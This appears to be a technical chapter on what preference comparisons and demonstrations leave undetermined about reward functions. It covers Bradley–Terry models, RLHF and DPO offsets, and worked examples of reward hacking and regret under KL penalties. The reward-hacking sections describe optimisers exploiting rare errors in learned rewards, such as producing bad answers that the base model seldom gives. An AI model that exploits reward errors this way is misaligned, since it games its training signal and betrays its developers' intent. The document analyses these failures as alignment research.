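This reply depends on an assumption that has to come from outside the data, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's main point. The assumption, that people usually do what is best for them, is also sometimes false. The naive gym member buys a membership and then goes home every time, which is the worst of the three available plans by the standard they had when they bought it. An observer who made this assumption would learn the wrong reward from them, and recording more of the same choices would not correct the error.

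## Working out what preference comparisons leave undetermined

People can often judge how well a task is done even when they can't demonstrate it. So instead of recording an expert, a designer can show someone two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function that gives the preferred pieces higher total reward. How much this narrows down the reward function depends on which pieces people compare and on how they make mistakes.

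Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo's work of 1929. If two pieces of behaviour have discounted total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$, a judge prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(G_1 - G_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Judges choose at random between equally good pieces and make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. They pick the better piece 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7. (The formula fixes the unit of reward. If nobody knows how noisy the judges are, the data determine rewards only up to a positive multiple.)

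### Whole runs and fragments

In the two-button example, only two whole runs begin at Start. Under both the true reward and the second reward, the run with Left totals 9 and the run with Right totals 2, so comparing whole runs can't separate the two rewards. Comparing shorter fragments can:

| First option against second option | Judges prefer the first under the true reward | Under the second reward |
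|---|---|---|
| Whole run with Left, whole run with Right | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One step in A, one step in B | 73% | 50% |
| Pressing Left only, pressing Right only | 12% | 99.9% |

Skalse and colleagues worked out what such comparisons leave undetermined in general, given unlimited data. They also considered gambles, in which a judge chooses between two probability distributions over whole runs.

| What people compare | Left open by Bradley–Terry judges | Left open by judges who never err |
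|---|---|---|
| Whole runs from starting states | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | The same, positive scaling and possibly more |
| Fragments of any length | Nothing | Positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps zero at zero and keeps the order of single rewards |
| Gambles over whole runs | No result | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and positive scaling |

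In every row, the rewards for transitions that never occur in the compared behaviour also stay open.

Shaping lowers the total reward of a whole run by the potential of its starting state, so the gaps between whole runs don't change if all starting states have the same potential. A fragment can stop before later penalties have cancelled an early bonus, so shaping changes the gaps between fragments. A fragment can also be a single step, and judges can compare it with an empty fragment, which has a total reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of judges preferring the step then give its reward.

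Under that model, comparisons of whole runs or of fragments rule out successor-state redistribution, but demonstrations do not. Each run includes the outcome that occurred, so judges can compare a lucky outcome of an action with an unlucky one.

### How mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Judges who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about a reward than judges who never err, whose comparisons reveal only the order of the runs. Suppose the Left button sends the agent to A 40% of the time and jams the other 60%, sending it to B. Left into A is worth 9, Right is worth 2, and Left into B is worth 0. Judges who never err would rank the three runs in that order, and they would give the same ranking if Right were worth 5. Left is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average, so it is better than Right if Right is worth 2 and worse if Right is worth 5. Error-free comparisons between these runs therefore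 can't determine which button is better, no matter how many are collected.

Bradley–Terry judges do settle it, because the log-odds of their choices equal the gap:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = G_1 - G_2.$$

They prefer the run with Right to the jammed run 88% of the time if the reward for Right is 2, and 99.3% of the time if it is 5.

Judges who never err can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards if they compare gambles. Suppose they choose between the run with Right and a gamble that gives Left into A with probability $p$ and the jammed run otherwise. They are indifferent at $p$ = 2/9 (22%) if Right gives a reward of 2, and at 56% if it gives 5. Comparing fragments of different lengths also gives some information about size. Two steps in A are worth 1.9 and three are worth 2.71, so if judges rank pressing Right between them, it is worth between 1.9 and 2.71 times as much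 as one step in A.

Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the sizes of reward differences from judges' mistakes depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose judges pick the worse run one time in ten, however far apart the runs are. A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model to equally many comparisons of each pair will place the run with Right exactly halfway between the other two. Left reaches A only 40% of the time, so the learner rates it below Right. Pressing Right then loses 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 in expected reward, and more data from the same judges would not help.

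Large reward gaps also take many comparisons to measure, because the chooser rarely picks the worse option. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss a standard bound on the error of learning from comparisons, which grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. They prove that a learner can avoid this growth if it also receives a reasonably accurate rating of how much better the preferred option is.

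Response times are easier to collect, and people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as all comparisons by one judge, because some people are faster than others. Under suitable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by preference strength can determine the reward except for its zero point and unit. In tests with simulated judges, the method needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. Real response times may follow the assumed pattern less closely than simulated ones.

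### Judges who look ahead

The results for fragments assume that judges add up the rewards inside a fragment and ignore what comes next. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that when a task gives reward only on success, every fragment that stops short of the goal has the same total, although some are clearly closer to success than others. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes instead that judges prefer the fragment with less regret, where an action's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best action in that state.

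If judges work this way, comparing fragments no longer distinguishes the two rewards. Pressing Right has a regret of 7 under both, and every other action has a regret of 0. The judges therefore rate a step in A and a step in B equally, even though the true reward is 1 for each step in A. A learner that wrongly assumes the judges compare sums of rewards would infer a reward of −7 for pressing Right and 0 for everything else. This is almost the log-policy reward from the previous section. It still favours Left here, but it contains no information about A.

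Judges may also react to how well the agent acted after its first press. Suppose A has a second button that gives no reward, and a clumsy agent always presses it. A run that starts with Left is then worth 9 for a competent agent and 0 for the clumsy one. Suppose also that nine runs in ten come from the clumsy agent, and the data contain the judges' verdicts and each run's first press, but not which agent was acting. The same verdicts would arise if every agent were competent but Left jammed nine times in ten. Left would then be worth only 0.9, and Right would be the better button. A learner that accepts this explanation presses Right and gets 7 less reward than it could have by pressing Left and acting competently afterward.

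Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch, in which the learner mistakes differences between policies for randomness in the environment. They propose labelling each fragment with the policy that produced it. On six simulated robot tasks, using few comparisons and data from policies of mixed quality, their method beat *Contrastive Preference Learning* every time, with success rates of 84% against 18% on the task with the largest gap. A method that learns an explicit reward did better than theirs on three of the six tasks, though narrowly on two. A program generated the preferences from estimated regret, which suits methods that assume regret, so the experiment doesn't establish that people judge by regret.

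### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies comparisons to language models. People see a prompt $x$ and two answers and choose one. A network called a reward model then learns a score $r(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. As Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), only the difference between the two scores affects this loss. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so we can add any number $b(x)$ to all the scores for that prompt without changing the fit. Every prompt has its own free offset.

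The offset is the part of the score that would measure how good the answers to a prompt are overall. Viano and colleagues note that we can't tell from a preference whether both answers are good or both are bad. Their extra ratings don't determine the offset either, because their method uses only the difference between the two ratings, which the offset doesn't affect.

Statisticians describe the same problem with a comparison graph, which has a node for each item and a link between any two items that judges have compared. Fang and colleagues point out that a global ranking requires a connected graph. The Bradley–Terry model determines all scores in a connected graph up to one common shift, but if the graph has separate parts, each part has its own shift. In RLHF, the items are prompt–answer pairs, and judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so the graph has at least one separate part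 per prompt.

A few links between the parts would remove the extra offsets in principle but might leave large errors. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. They prove a bound on the error in the estimated gap between two items. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the resistance between the items. If judges compare two answers 100 times, the resistance is 0.01. If only a chain of ten such links connects the answers, the resistance is 0.1 and the main term is about three times as large. If a single comparison connects two prompts, the resistance between an answer to one and an answer to the other is at least 1, however many comparisons judges make within each prompt.

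The data don't determine the offsets, even though a reward model uses the same network for all prompts and so scores every answer, including answers to prompts that judges never saw. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a score that is a weighted sum of features and show that comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences between answers. For example, the length of the prompt is the same for both answers, so its weight never affects the fit. The learned weight depends on where training started or on some other convention.

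### Why the offset cancels in training

The usual next step is to train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the model can go in exploiting errors in the learned score. To find the best policy, define

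$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the divergence and regrouping turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is 0 only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

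Adding an offset $b(x)$ to every score multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$. The factors cancel, so the policy doesn't change. Multiplying every score by a positive number $c$ has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores leaves this at 73%. Doubling both scores raises it to 88%, and so does halving $\beta$.

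Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to skip the reward model. Write $w(x,y)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Solving the formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log w(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In practice, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer. But $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it acts as an offset and cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

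$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. Its implicit score is the log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which corresponds to choosing the offset that makes $\log Z(x)$ zero.

### When DPO and reward-model training agree

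In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the reference model is good enough. Their condition is that, for every pair,

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

This overstates the difference between the methods. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that

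$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta},$$

whether or not the condition holds. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a sufficiently flexible model, both methods arrive at this policy. The condition determines whether the policy prefers the better answer.

Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 1% of the time and the worse one 99%, the better answer scores higher by 2, and $\beta = 1$. The log-odds of the better answer rise from −4.6 to −2.6, so the best policy still gives it only 7% of the time. DPO's loss reaches its minimum at the same 7%. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that the loss can fall while the model still gives the worse answer more often, but a perfectly trained RLHF model would do the same. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the better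 answer's share to 60% under both methods.

The methods do differ when data are limited. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO's implicit scores can grow without limit and that they generalise worse to unfamiliar data than a separate reward model's scores. Lambert reports that in several comparisons DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning methods, which train on fresh answers from the current model. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, there is no true score for either method to recover. For example, if people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, no set of scores reproduces their preferences.

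### When the offset changes the best answer

The offset cancels only when every decision is between answers to the same prompt. Lambert describes two ways to pick a model's best answers for further training. One takes the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so offsets don't matter. The other takes the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five scores include no answer to the fifth prompt. Adding 0.7 to every score for that prompt doesn't change any comparison between answers to the same prompt, but it gives the fifth prompt's answers four of the top five places.

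In a conversation, an offset can change the best policy, because the model's answer influences what the user writes next. Consider a two-turn conversation without discounting or a KL penalty. At the first prompt, the model can give answer $u$, which has a true reward of 2 and leads to prompt 1, or answer $v$, which has a true reward of 0 and leads to prompt 2. The best reply to prompt 1 or prompt 2 has a true reward of 1. Suppose the learned reward is correct except for an offset of 3 on prompt 2.

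| First answer | Total under the true reward | Total under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, then the best reply to prompt 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| $v$, then the best reply to prompt 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 |

The learned reward fits every comparison between answers to the same prompt, but a model that optimises it gives answer $v$ and loses 2 in true reward. Any offset above 2 on prompt 2 has this effect, unless prompt 1 has a similar offset. With a KL penalty, the offset of 3 still raises the value of reaching prompt 2 by 3, because it adds 3 to $\beta \log Z(x)$.

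DPO, trained on the same comparisons one turn at a time, would favour $u$, because it never adds up rewards across turns. But suppose replies to prompt 2 really are worth 3 more, perhaps because $v$ asks a question that lets the model help much better afterwards. Then $v$ is the right choice, but judges who rate each answer on its own would make the same comparisons, so DPO would still favour $u$. Having judges compare the two whole conversations would show which case applies.

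Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the exact condition for a harmless offset. All rewards with the same KL-regularised best policy have the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log w(x,y) + b(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(x')\big],$$

where $w(x,y)$ is again the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the best policy and the reference model, and $x'$ is the next prompt, including the conversation so far. This is the formula for soft-optimal demonstrators with the reference model added. After a single turn there is no next prompt, so the last term disappears and any offset is harmless. In a longer conversation, an offset of 3 on prompt 2 is harmless only if the answers that lead there lose 3. In the example, $v$ would have to score −3, but the comparisons between $u$ and $v$ rule that out because they fix the gap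 at 2.

Kim and colleagues score answers by regret, which is the same for all rewards of this form, so they don't have to choose an offset. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method won 55% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of single instructions, while DPO won 33%. KTO, which doesn't use regret, won 52%, so most of the gain over DPO may have little to do with offsets.

Another option they discuss is to fix the offsets by convention, for instance by giving "I don't know" a score of 0 after every prompt. In the two-turn example, this removes the false 3 points if "I don't know" is equally good after both prompts. If it is worse after one of them, the convention makes the scores of the other answers to that prompt too high, and the model may again steer the conversation towards the wrong prompt.

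## When the environment stays the same but the policies change

A learned reward can lead to regret when only the policies change and the agent still works in the environment that produced the data, with the same dynamics and discount factor. The best policy may be unavailable, or an entropy or KL term may pull the optimiser away from it. Optimisation can also lead the agent to behave in ways that the data hardly cover.

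### When the best policy is unavailable

We can add a third button, Middle, to the two-button example. Pressing it gives 5 and leads to B. The true values are then 9 for Left, 5 for Middle and 2 for Right, so an optimal expert always presses Left. A learner that sees only this behaviour may infer a reward that makes Left worth 9, Middle 1 and Right 8, which fits the behaviour just as well.

| | Left | Middle | Right | Best button | Best button without Left |
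|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | 5 | 2 | Left | Middle |
| Learned reward | 9 | 1 | 8 | Left | Right |

As long as the agent can press Left, the learned reward does no harm. If Left is unavailable, the agent presses Right and gets 2 when it could have had 5. The regret is 3, the worst possible with these two buttons. (Regret compares the agent with the best policy it could have chosen, so the 4 that anyone would lose by giving up Left doesn't count.)

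A safety rule might ban Left outright or only limit how often the agent can press it. If the limit is half the time, the best policy is to choose Left or Middle with equal probability, which earns 7 on average. An agent optimizing the learned reward chooses between Left and Right instead, which earns 5.5. A small network can have the same effect as a ban if pressing Left takes a precise movement that the network can't produce.

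Training can also stop too early. Many agents learn by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose such an agent starts out pressing Right almost always and Middle practically never. With small steps of a fixed size, it moves from Right to Left at a speed proportional to the gap in value between them. This gap is 7 under the true reward but only 1 under the learned one, so training on the learned reward takes about seven times as long. If training stops before then, the agent still presses Right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies this as a harmful error separate from reward hacking. If a bad output starts out more likely than the best one, a mediocre learned reward for it can slow training, even though that reward is too low to make the bad output the final choice.

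Skalse and Abate's result applies to almost every environment, since the only exceptions have one state and two actions. Particular experts can still reveal the policy order. If an expert with three buttons uses two of them and never the third, the two must be equally good and the third worse, which determines the full order. But an expert who uses only one button doesn't show how the other two compare.

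### Why preserving the whole order is enough

If a learned reward has the same policy order as the true one, removing policies can't cause regret. Finding the best policy in a class only takes comparisons between its members, and the two rewards agree on all of these comparisons. So for every class $\Pi$ that has a best policy,

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\text{learned}}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

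The same property helps when training stops early, because any update that raises the learned return also raises the true return.

Data from a soft-optimal expert provide this protection. With $\alpha = 1$, the expert presses Left about 55 times as often as Middle, and Middle about 20 times as often as Right. A learner can infer from these odds that Middle is better than Right by 3, so it chooses Middle when Left disappears.

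Someone who doesn't know in advance which policies will be available needs nearly this much. Suppose the true reward ranks one policy strictly above another, and the learned reward reverses them or makes them equal. If these two are the only policies available, the optimiser may choose the worse one. Less is needed when the possible restrictions are known beforehand. For example, if the only possible restriction is a ban on Left, the learned reward only has to rank Left first and Middle second.

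### How entropy and KL terms make scale matter

Preserving the order is not enough to keep the optimal policy unchanged when the objective includes an entropy bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the rewards in the original two-button example lowers the soft-optimal probability of Left from 0.999 to 0.971. Regret under the true reward rises from about 0.006 to 0.2, which is still small because Left is far better than Right compared with the size of the bonus.

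With a KL penalty, the same change of scale can cause much more regret, because the penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy that may be bad. Suppose the reference presses Left only 1% of the time, and the penalty has weight $\beta = 1$. The best policy multiplies the reference's odds of Left by $e^{7}$, which raises the probability of Left to 92%. Halving the rewards reduces the multiplier to $e^{3.5}$ and the probability to 25%. The regret rises from 0.6 to 5.2, although the two rewards rank all policies identically.

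Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call the inverse of the penalty weight the optimisation pressure. Rescaling a reward also changes this pressure, so a value of $\beta$ that worked for one learned reward is a poor guide to what will work for another unless both have the same scale. Raising the pressure doesn't always help, because it also amplifies any errors in the reward.

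### Why two rewards almost always conflict somewhere

A designer might hope for a middle ground, with a learned reward that is cruder than the true one but never contradicts it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines whether this is possible. It calls two rewards hackable on a class of policies if the class contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

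Two rewards conflict on a class of policies if switching from one policy in the class to another raises expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A reward is trivial on the class if all its policies have the same expected return. The main theorem is that, over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards never conflict only if they rank the policies in the same order.

For example, a cruder reward might make the three buttons worth 9, 2 and 2. This ties Middle and Right but never reverses the true ranking of the buttons. A policy that presses Left one time in five and Right otherwise earns 3.4 under both rewards. Always pressing Middle earns 5 under the true reward but 2 under the crude one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

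This example contains the simplest proof. Under the true reward, always pressing Middle is worth as much as pressing Left 3/7 of the time and Right otherwise. Under the crude reward, it is worth as much as always pressing Right. Any mixture that presses Left some of the time, but less than 3/7, is therefore worse than Middle under one reward and better under the other. Two rewards avoid this conflict only if every policy is worth the same mixture of the best and worst policies under both, which means that both rewards put the policies in the same order.

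The argument relies on policies that make one random choice at the start and then stick to it. With many states, an ordinary policy usually can't do this, because it chooses afresh at every step. For example, an agent in a hallway will reach an end if it picks a random direction once and keeps going, but it will wander back and forth if it picks again at every step.

The proof for ordinary policies uses the occupancy measure, which lists how often each action occurs under a policy, discounting later occurrences. It has three steps:

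1. Expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The policies with equal return under a reward therefore lie on a flat surface, or on a straight line if the space has two dimensions.
2. Around a policy that gives every action some probability, small changes of policy can move the occupancy measure in any direction within its space. If the flat surfaces of the two rewards cross there, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a conflict. If they coincide but the rewards increase in opposite directions, a conflict also arises.
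3. So without a conflict, the surfaces must coincide and the rewards must increase in the same direction. Because the returns are linear, agreement around one policy extends to all policies.

The proof only uses a small region around one policy, so the theorem covers any class that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. The theorem therefore still applies if the class is restricted to policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the maximum, or to nearly deterministic policies, which give one action in each state at least, say, 99% of the probability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof, which compares the gradients of the two returns and also covers returns that differ because of the dynamics rather than the reward.

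Finite policy classes also allow rewards that never conflict but aren't equivalent. The crude reward and the true reward are such a pair if the agent may choose only among always-Left, always-Middle and always-Right. In general, one can find a reward like this by changing the true reward continuously into its negative and stopping when two policies first tie, before any ranking has reversed. In the example, lowering the value of Middle from 5 produces the first tie at 2.

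According to the original theorem, this works for any finite class with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the proof also requires that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. The original two-button example does not meet this condition. In that example, a reward that makes Left and Right equal is trivial. Any other reward ranks one above the other, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or conflicts with it. A non-trivial reward that is neither equivalent nor conflicting requires the third button.

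In infinite policy classes that contain no open set, the crude reward may or may not conflict with the true one. They never conflict if the agent may press Left or use any mixture of Middle and Right, but the earlier conflict returns if it may press Middle or use any mixture of Left and Right.

The definition ignores ties and the size of conflicts, which limits what the theorem means for regret. The crude reward never conflicts with the true one on the three single-button policies, but if Left is banned, it makes Middle and Right equal, so the agent may press Right and lose 3. Conflicts also exist among policies within 0.01 of the maximum true return, but none can lower the true return by more than 0.01. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting standard for a safe proxy clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should include a threshold for how low the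 true reward must fall. That objection is right about what "reward hacking" should mean. The theorem is still useful as a warning that simplifying a reward cannot make it safe unless the designer also controls which policies the optimiser can choose.

### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward is usually reported with its average error on test data, which come from one set of policies. Optimising the reward then produces a different policy. If that policy mostly visits states where there were few data, the average error is a poor guide to the learned reward's accuracy there.

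Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when a low average error guarantees low regret. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$. They measure the error of a learned reward $\hat R$ as a fraction of the range of true rewards and require that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\max R - \min R}\right] \le \epsilon.$$

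A data distribution is safe if optimising each $\hat R$ that passes this test produces a policy with scaled regret below a chosen limit $L$. Scaled regret is again the regret divided by the gap in return between the best and worst policies.

Their first result is encouraging. If $D$ gives every action in every state some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. It suffices that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}{\max R - \min R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L.$$

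The permitted error shrinks in proportion to the minimum of $D$, which is a problem in large environments. If an environment has a million combinations of state and action, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof wouldn't remove this problem.

The guarantee weakens quickly in the original two-button example, where returns differ by at most 7 and rewards by at most 2. If the data contain equal shares of Left, Right, steps in A and steps in B, the bound allows an average error of about 6% of the reward range with $L = 1$. If the data instead come from a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$, and we sample steps in proportion to their discounted visits, a tenth of the data comes from Start and the rest from A and B. The expert presses Right only 0.09% of the time, so Right makes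 up about 0.009% of the data, and the bound allows an average error of only 0.002%.

A slightly larger error than that can cause failure. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except that it gives 9.1 instead of 2 for pressing Right. The error for that action is large, but averaged over the expert's data it is 0.03% of the reward range. An agent that optimises this reward presses Right and has a true regret of 7.

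The general version of this failure needs only two conditions:

- Some policy has a scaled regret of at least $L$.
- The state–action pairs that this policy ever visits make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data.

Then the distribution is unsafe. Suppose we give those pairs the highest reward that occurs anywhere and leave the others alone. Each changed reward is off by at most the full range, and the changes affect less than $\epsilon$ of the data, so the average error stays below $\epsilon$. But the bad policy now gets the highest possible reward at every step, which makes it optimal. In the two-button example, pressing Right and every step in B would each give a reward of 2, so Right would be worth 20.

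Sometimes no choice of data is safe. Suppose there are more than 1,000 bad policies, no two of which ever visit the same state–action pair, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1%. However we distribute the data, at least one of these policies gets less than 0.1% of it, and the argument above applies to that policy. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can answer a dangerous request in so many unusual styles, such as with an emoji in place of every space, that training data can't cover them all well.

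For agents without a regularisation term, the paper also gives an exact test, a list of linear inequalities that a distribution satisfies if and only if it is safe. In the two-button example, each button must make up more than $2\epsilon/7$ of the data, and A and B more than $18\epsilon/7$ each. A and B need nine times as much because an error there counts again on every later step. If the permitted error $\epsilon$ is 1%, these thresholds are about 0.3% and 2.6%. However, computing the inequalities requires the true reward, so the test has little practical use except for studying small examples.

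Thin coverage leaves a state's reward almost as unconstrained as if no policy could reach the state. An unreachable state's reward can take any value without affecting the fit, and if a state makes up a thousandth of the data, an error of 1 in its reward adds only 0.001 to the average error. No agent can exploit an error in an unreachable state, but an agent optimising the learned reward can go to a rarely visited state and stay there. B is an example, because the expert almost never goes there but a single press of Right reaches it.

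These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if one bad reward function passes the error test, even if no real learning algorithm would find that function. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, since the theorems establish that low test error can't by itself rule out high regret, but not how often the two occur together.

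### How much a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty is a natural remedy to try because it discourages the policy from moving far from the reference. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover everything and the reference policy isn't already the best policy under the penalised objective, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference.

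But again the error may have to be impractically small, and their negative results also hold with the penalty. For regularised training in general, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to what some deterministic worst policy does. For RLHF, they assume that people compare answers drawn from the reference model and that this model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one answer that is bad enough and that the reference model is unlikely enough to give. Language models easily meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

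The best policy can frequently give a bad answer that the reference almost never gives, because the score needed to overcome the penalty rises slowly as the answer becomes rarer. Suppose the reference gives a bad answer with probability one in a million, all other answers score 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the learned reward gives the bad answer a score of 16, the best policy produces it about 90% of the time. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, a score of about 23 would have the same effect, but the answer would contribute about 700 times less to the average error, making the problem much harder to detect from that average.

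These examples depend on very large scores, so limiting the scores helps. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range $W$, the best policy can't make any answer more than $e^{W/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference. With $W = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, this factor is about 148, and the one-in-a-million answer stays below 0.015%. But the factor depends on the ratio $W/\beta$, so doubling all the scores without changing $\beta$ squares it to about 22,000, and the same answer could then reach 2%.

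Much smaller scoring errors can make bad outputs common after training if those outputs are merely uncommon under the base model. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model whose good output has a true reward of 0 and whose bad outputs have a true reward of −1. Suppose the bad outputs make up 0.1% of the base model's outputs, and an automated judge mistakenly scores them 1. The judge's average error over the base model's outputs is only 0.002. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises the share of bad outputs to 13%. Halving $\beta$, or doubling the judge's scores, raises it to 96%.

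They also prove a general bound that separates the two causes of this failure. If $\hat R$ is the reward used in training and $\rho$ the distribution of the labelled outputs, the regret under the KL-penalised objective is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \cdot C \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}\big(R - \hat R\big).$$

The variance measures how much the error differs from one labelled output to another, so a constant offset doesn't affect it. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelled data. This maximum covers policies trained on $R$, on $\hat R$ and on every weighted average of the two. In the example with 96% bad outputs, the variance is only 0.004 if the labelled outputs come from the base model, but the coverage factor is about 960. The resulting bound is about 19, and true rewards differ by at most 1, so the bound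 gives no guarantee even though the error is small.

Whether a KL penalty works depends on how quickly large errors in the learned reward become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. If the error is light-tailed (large errors are extremely rare) and independent of the true utility, the best policy under the penalty improves the true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward, even after the penalty, with hardly any more true utility than the base policy. A policy that always produces an output to which the base policy gives probability $p$ incurs a penalty of about $\beta \log(1/p)$. With a heavy tail, the size of the available errors grows faster than this penalty, so searching for ever rarer errors keeps raising the penalized reward. Averaging the error over typical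 outputs gives almost no information about which kind of tail it has.

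## When the dynamics or the discount factor change

So far, the agent has worked in the environment where its reward was checked or learned. In practice, people often learn a reward in one environment and optimise it in another, which is called transfer. For example, as Skalse and colleagues point out, they may learn it in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real environment. Changing the discount factor creates the same kind of mismatch, even if the environment stays the same.

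In the original two-button example, each button has the same value under the true reward as under the second reward. The table shows the effect of swapping the buttons' destinations, so that Left leads to B and Right to A, and the effect of keeping the original destinations but lowering the discount factor to 0.5.

| | True reward (Left, Right) | Second reward (Left, Right) | Regret of optimising the second reward |
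|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 9, 2 | 9, 2 | 0 |
| Swapped destinations | 0, 11 | 9, 2 | 11 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 1, 2 | 9, 2 | 1 |

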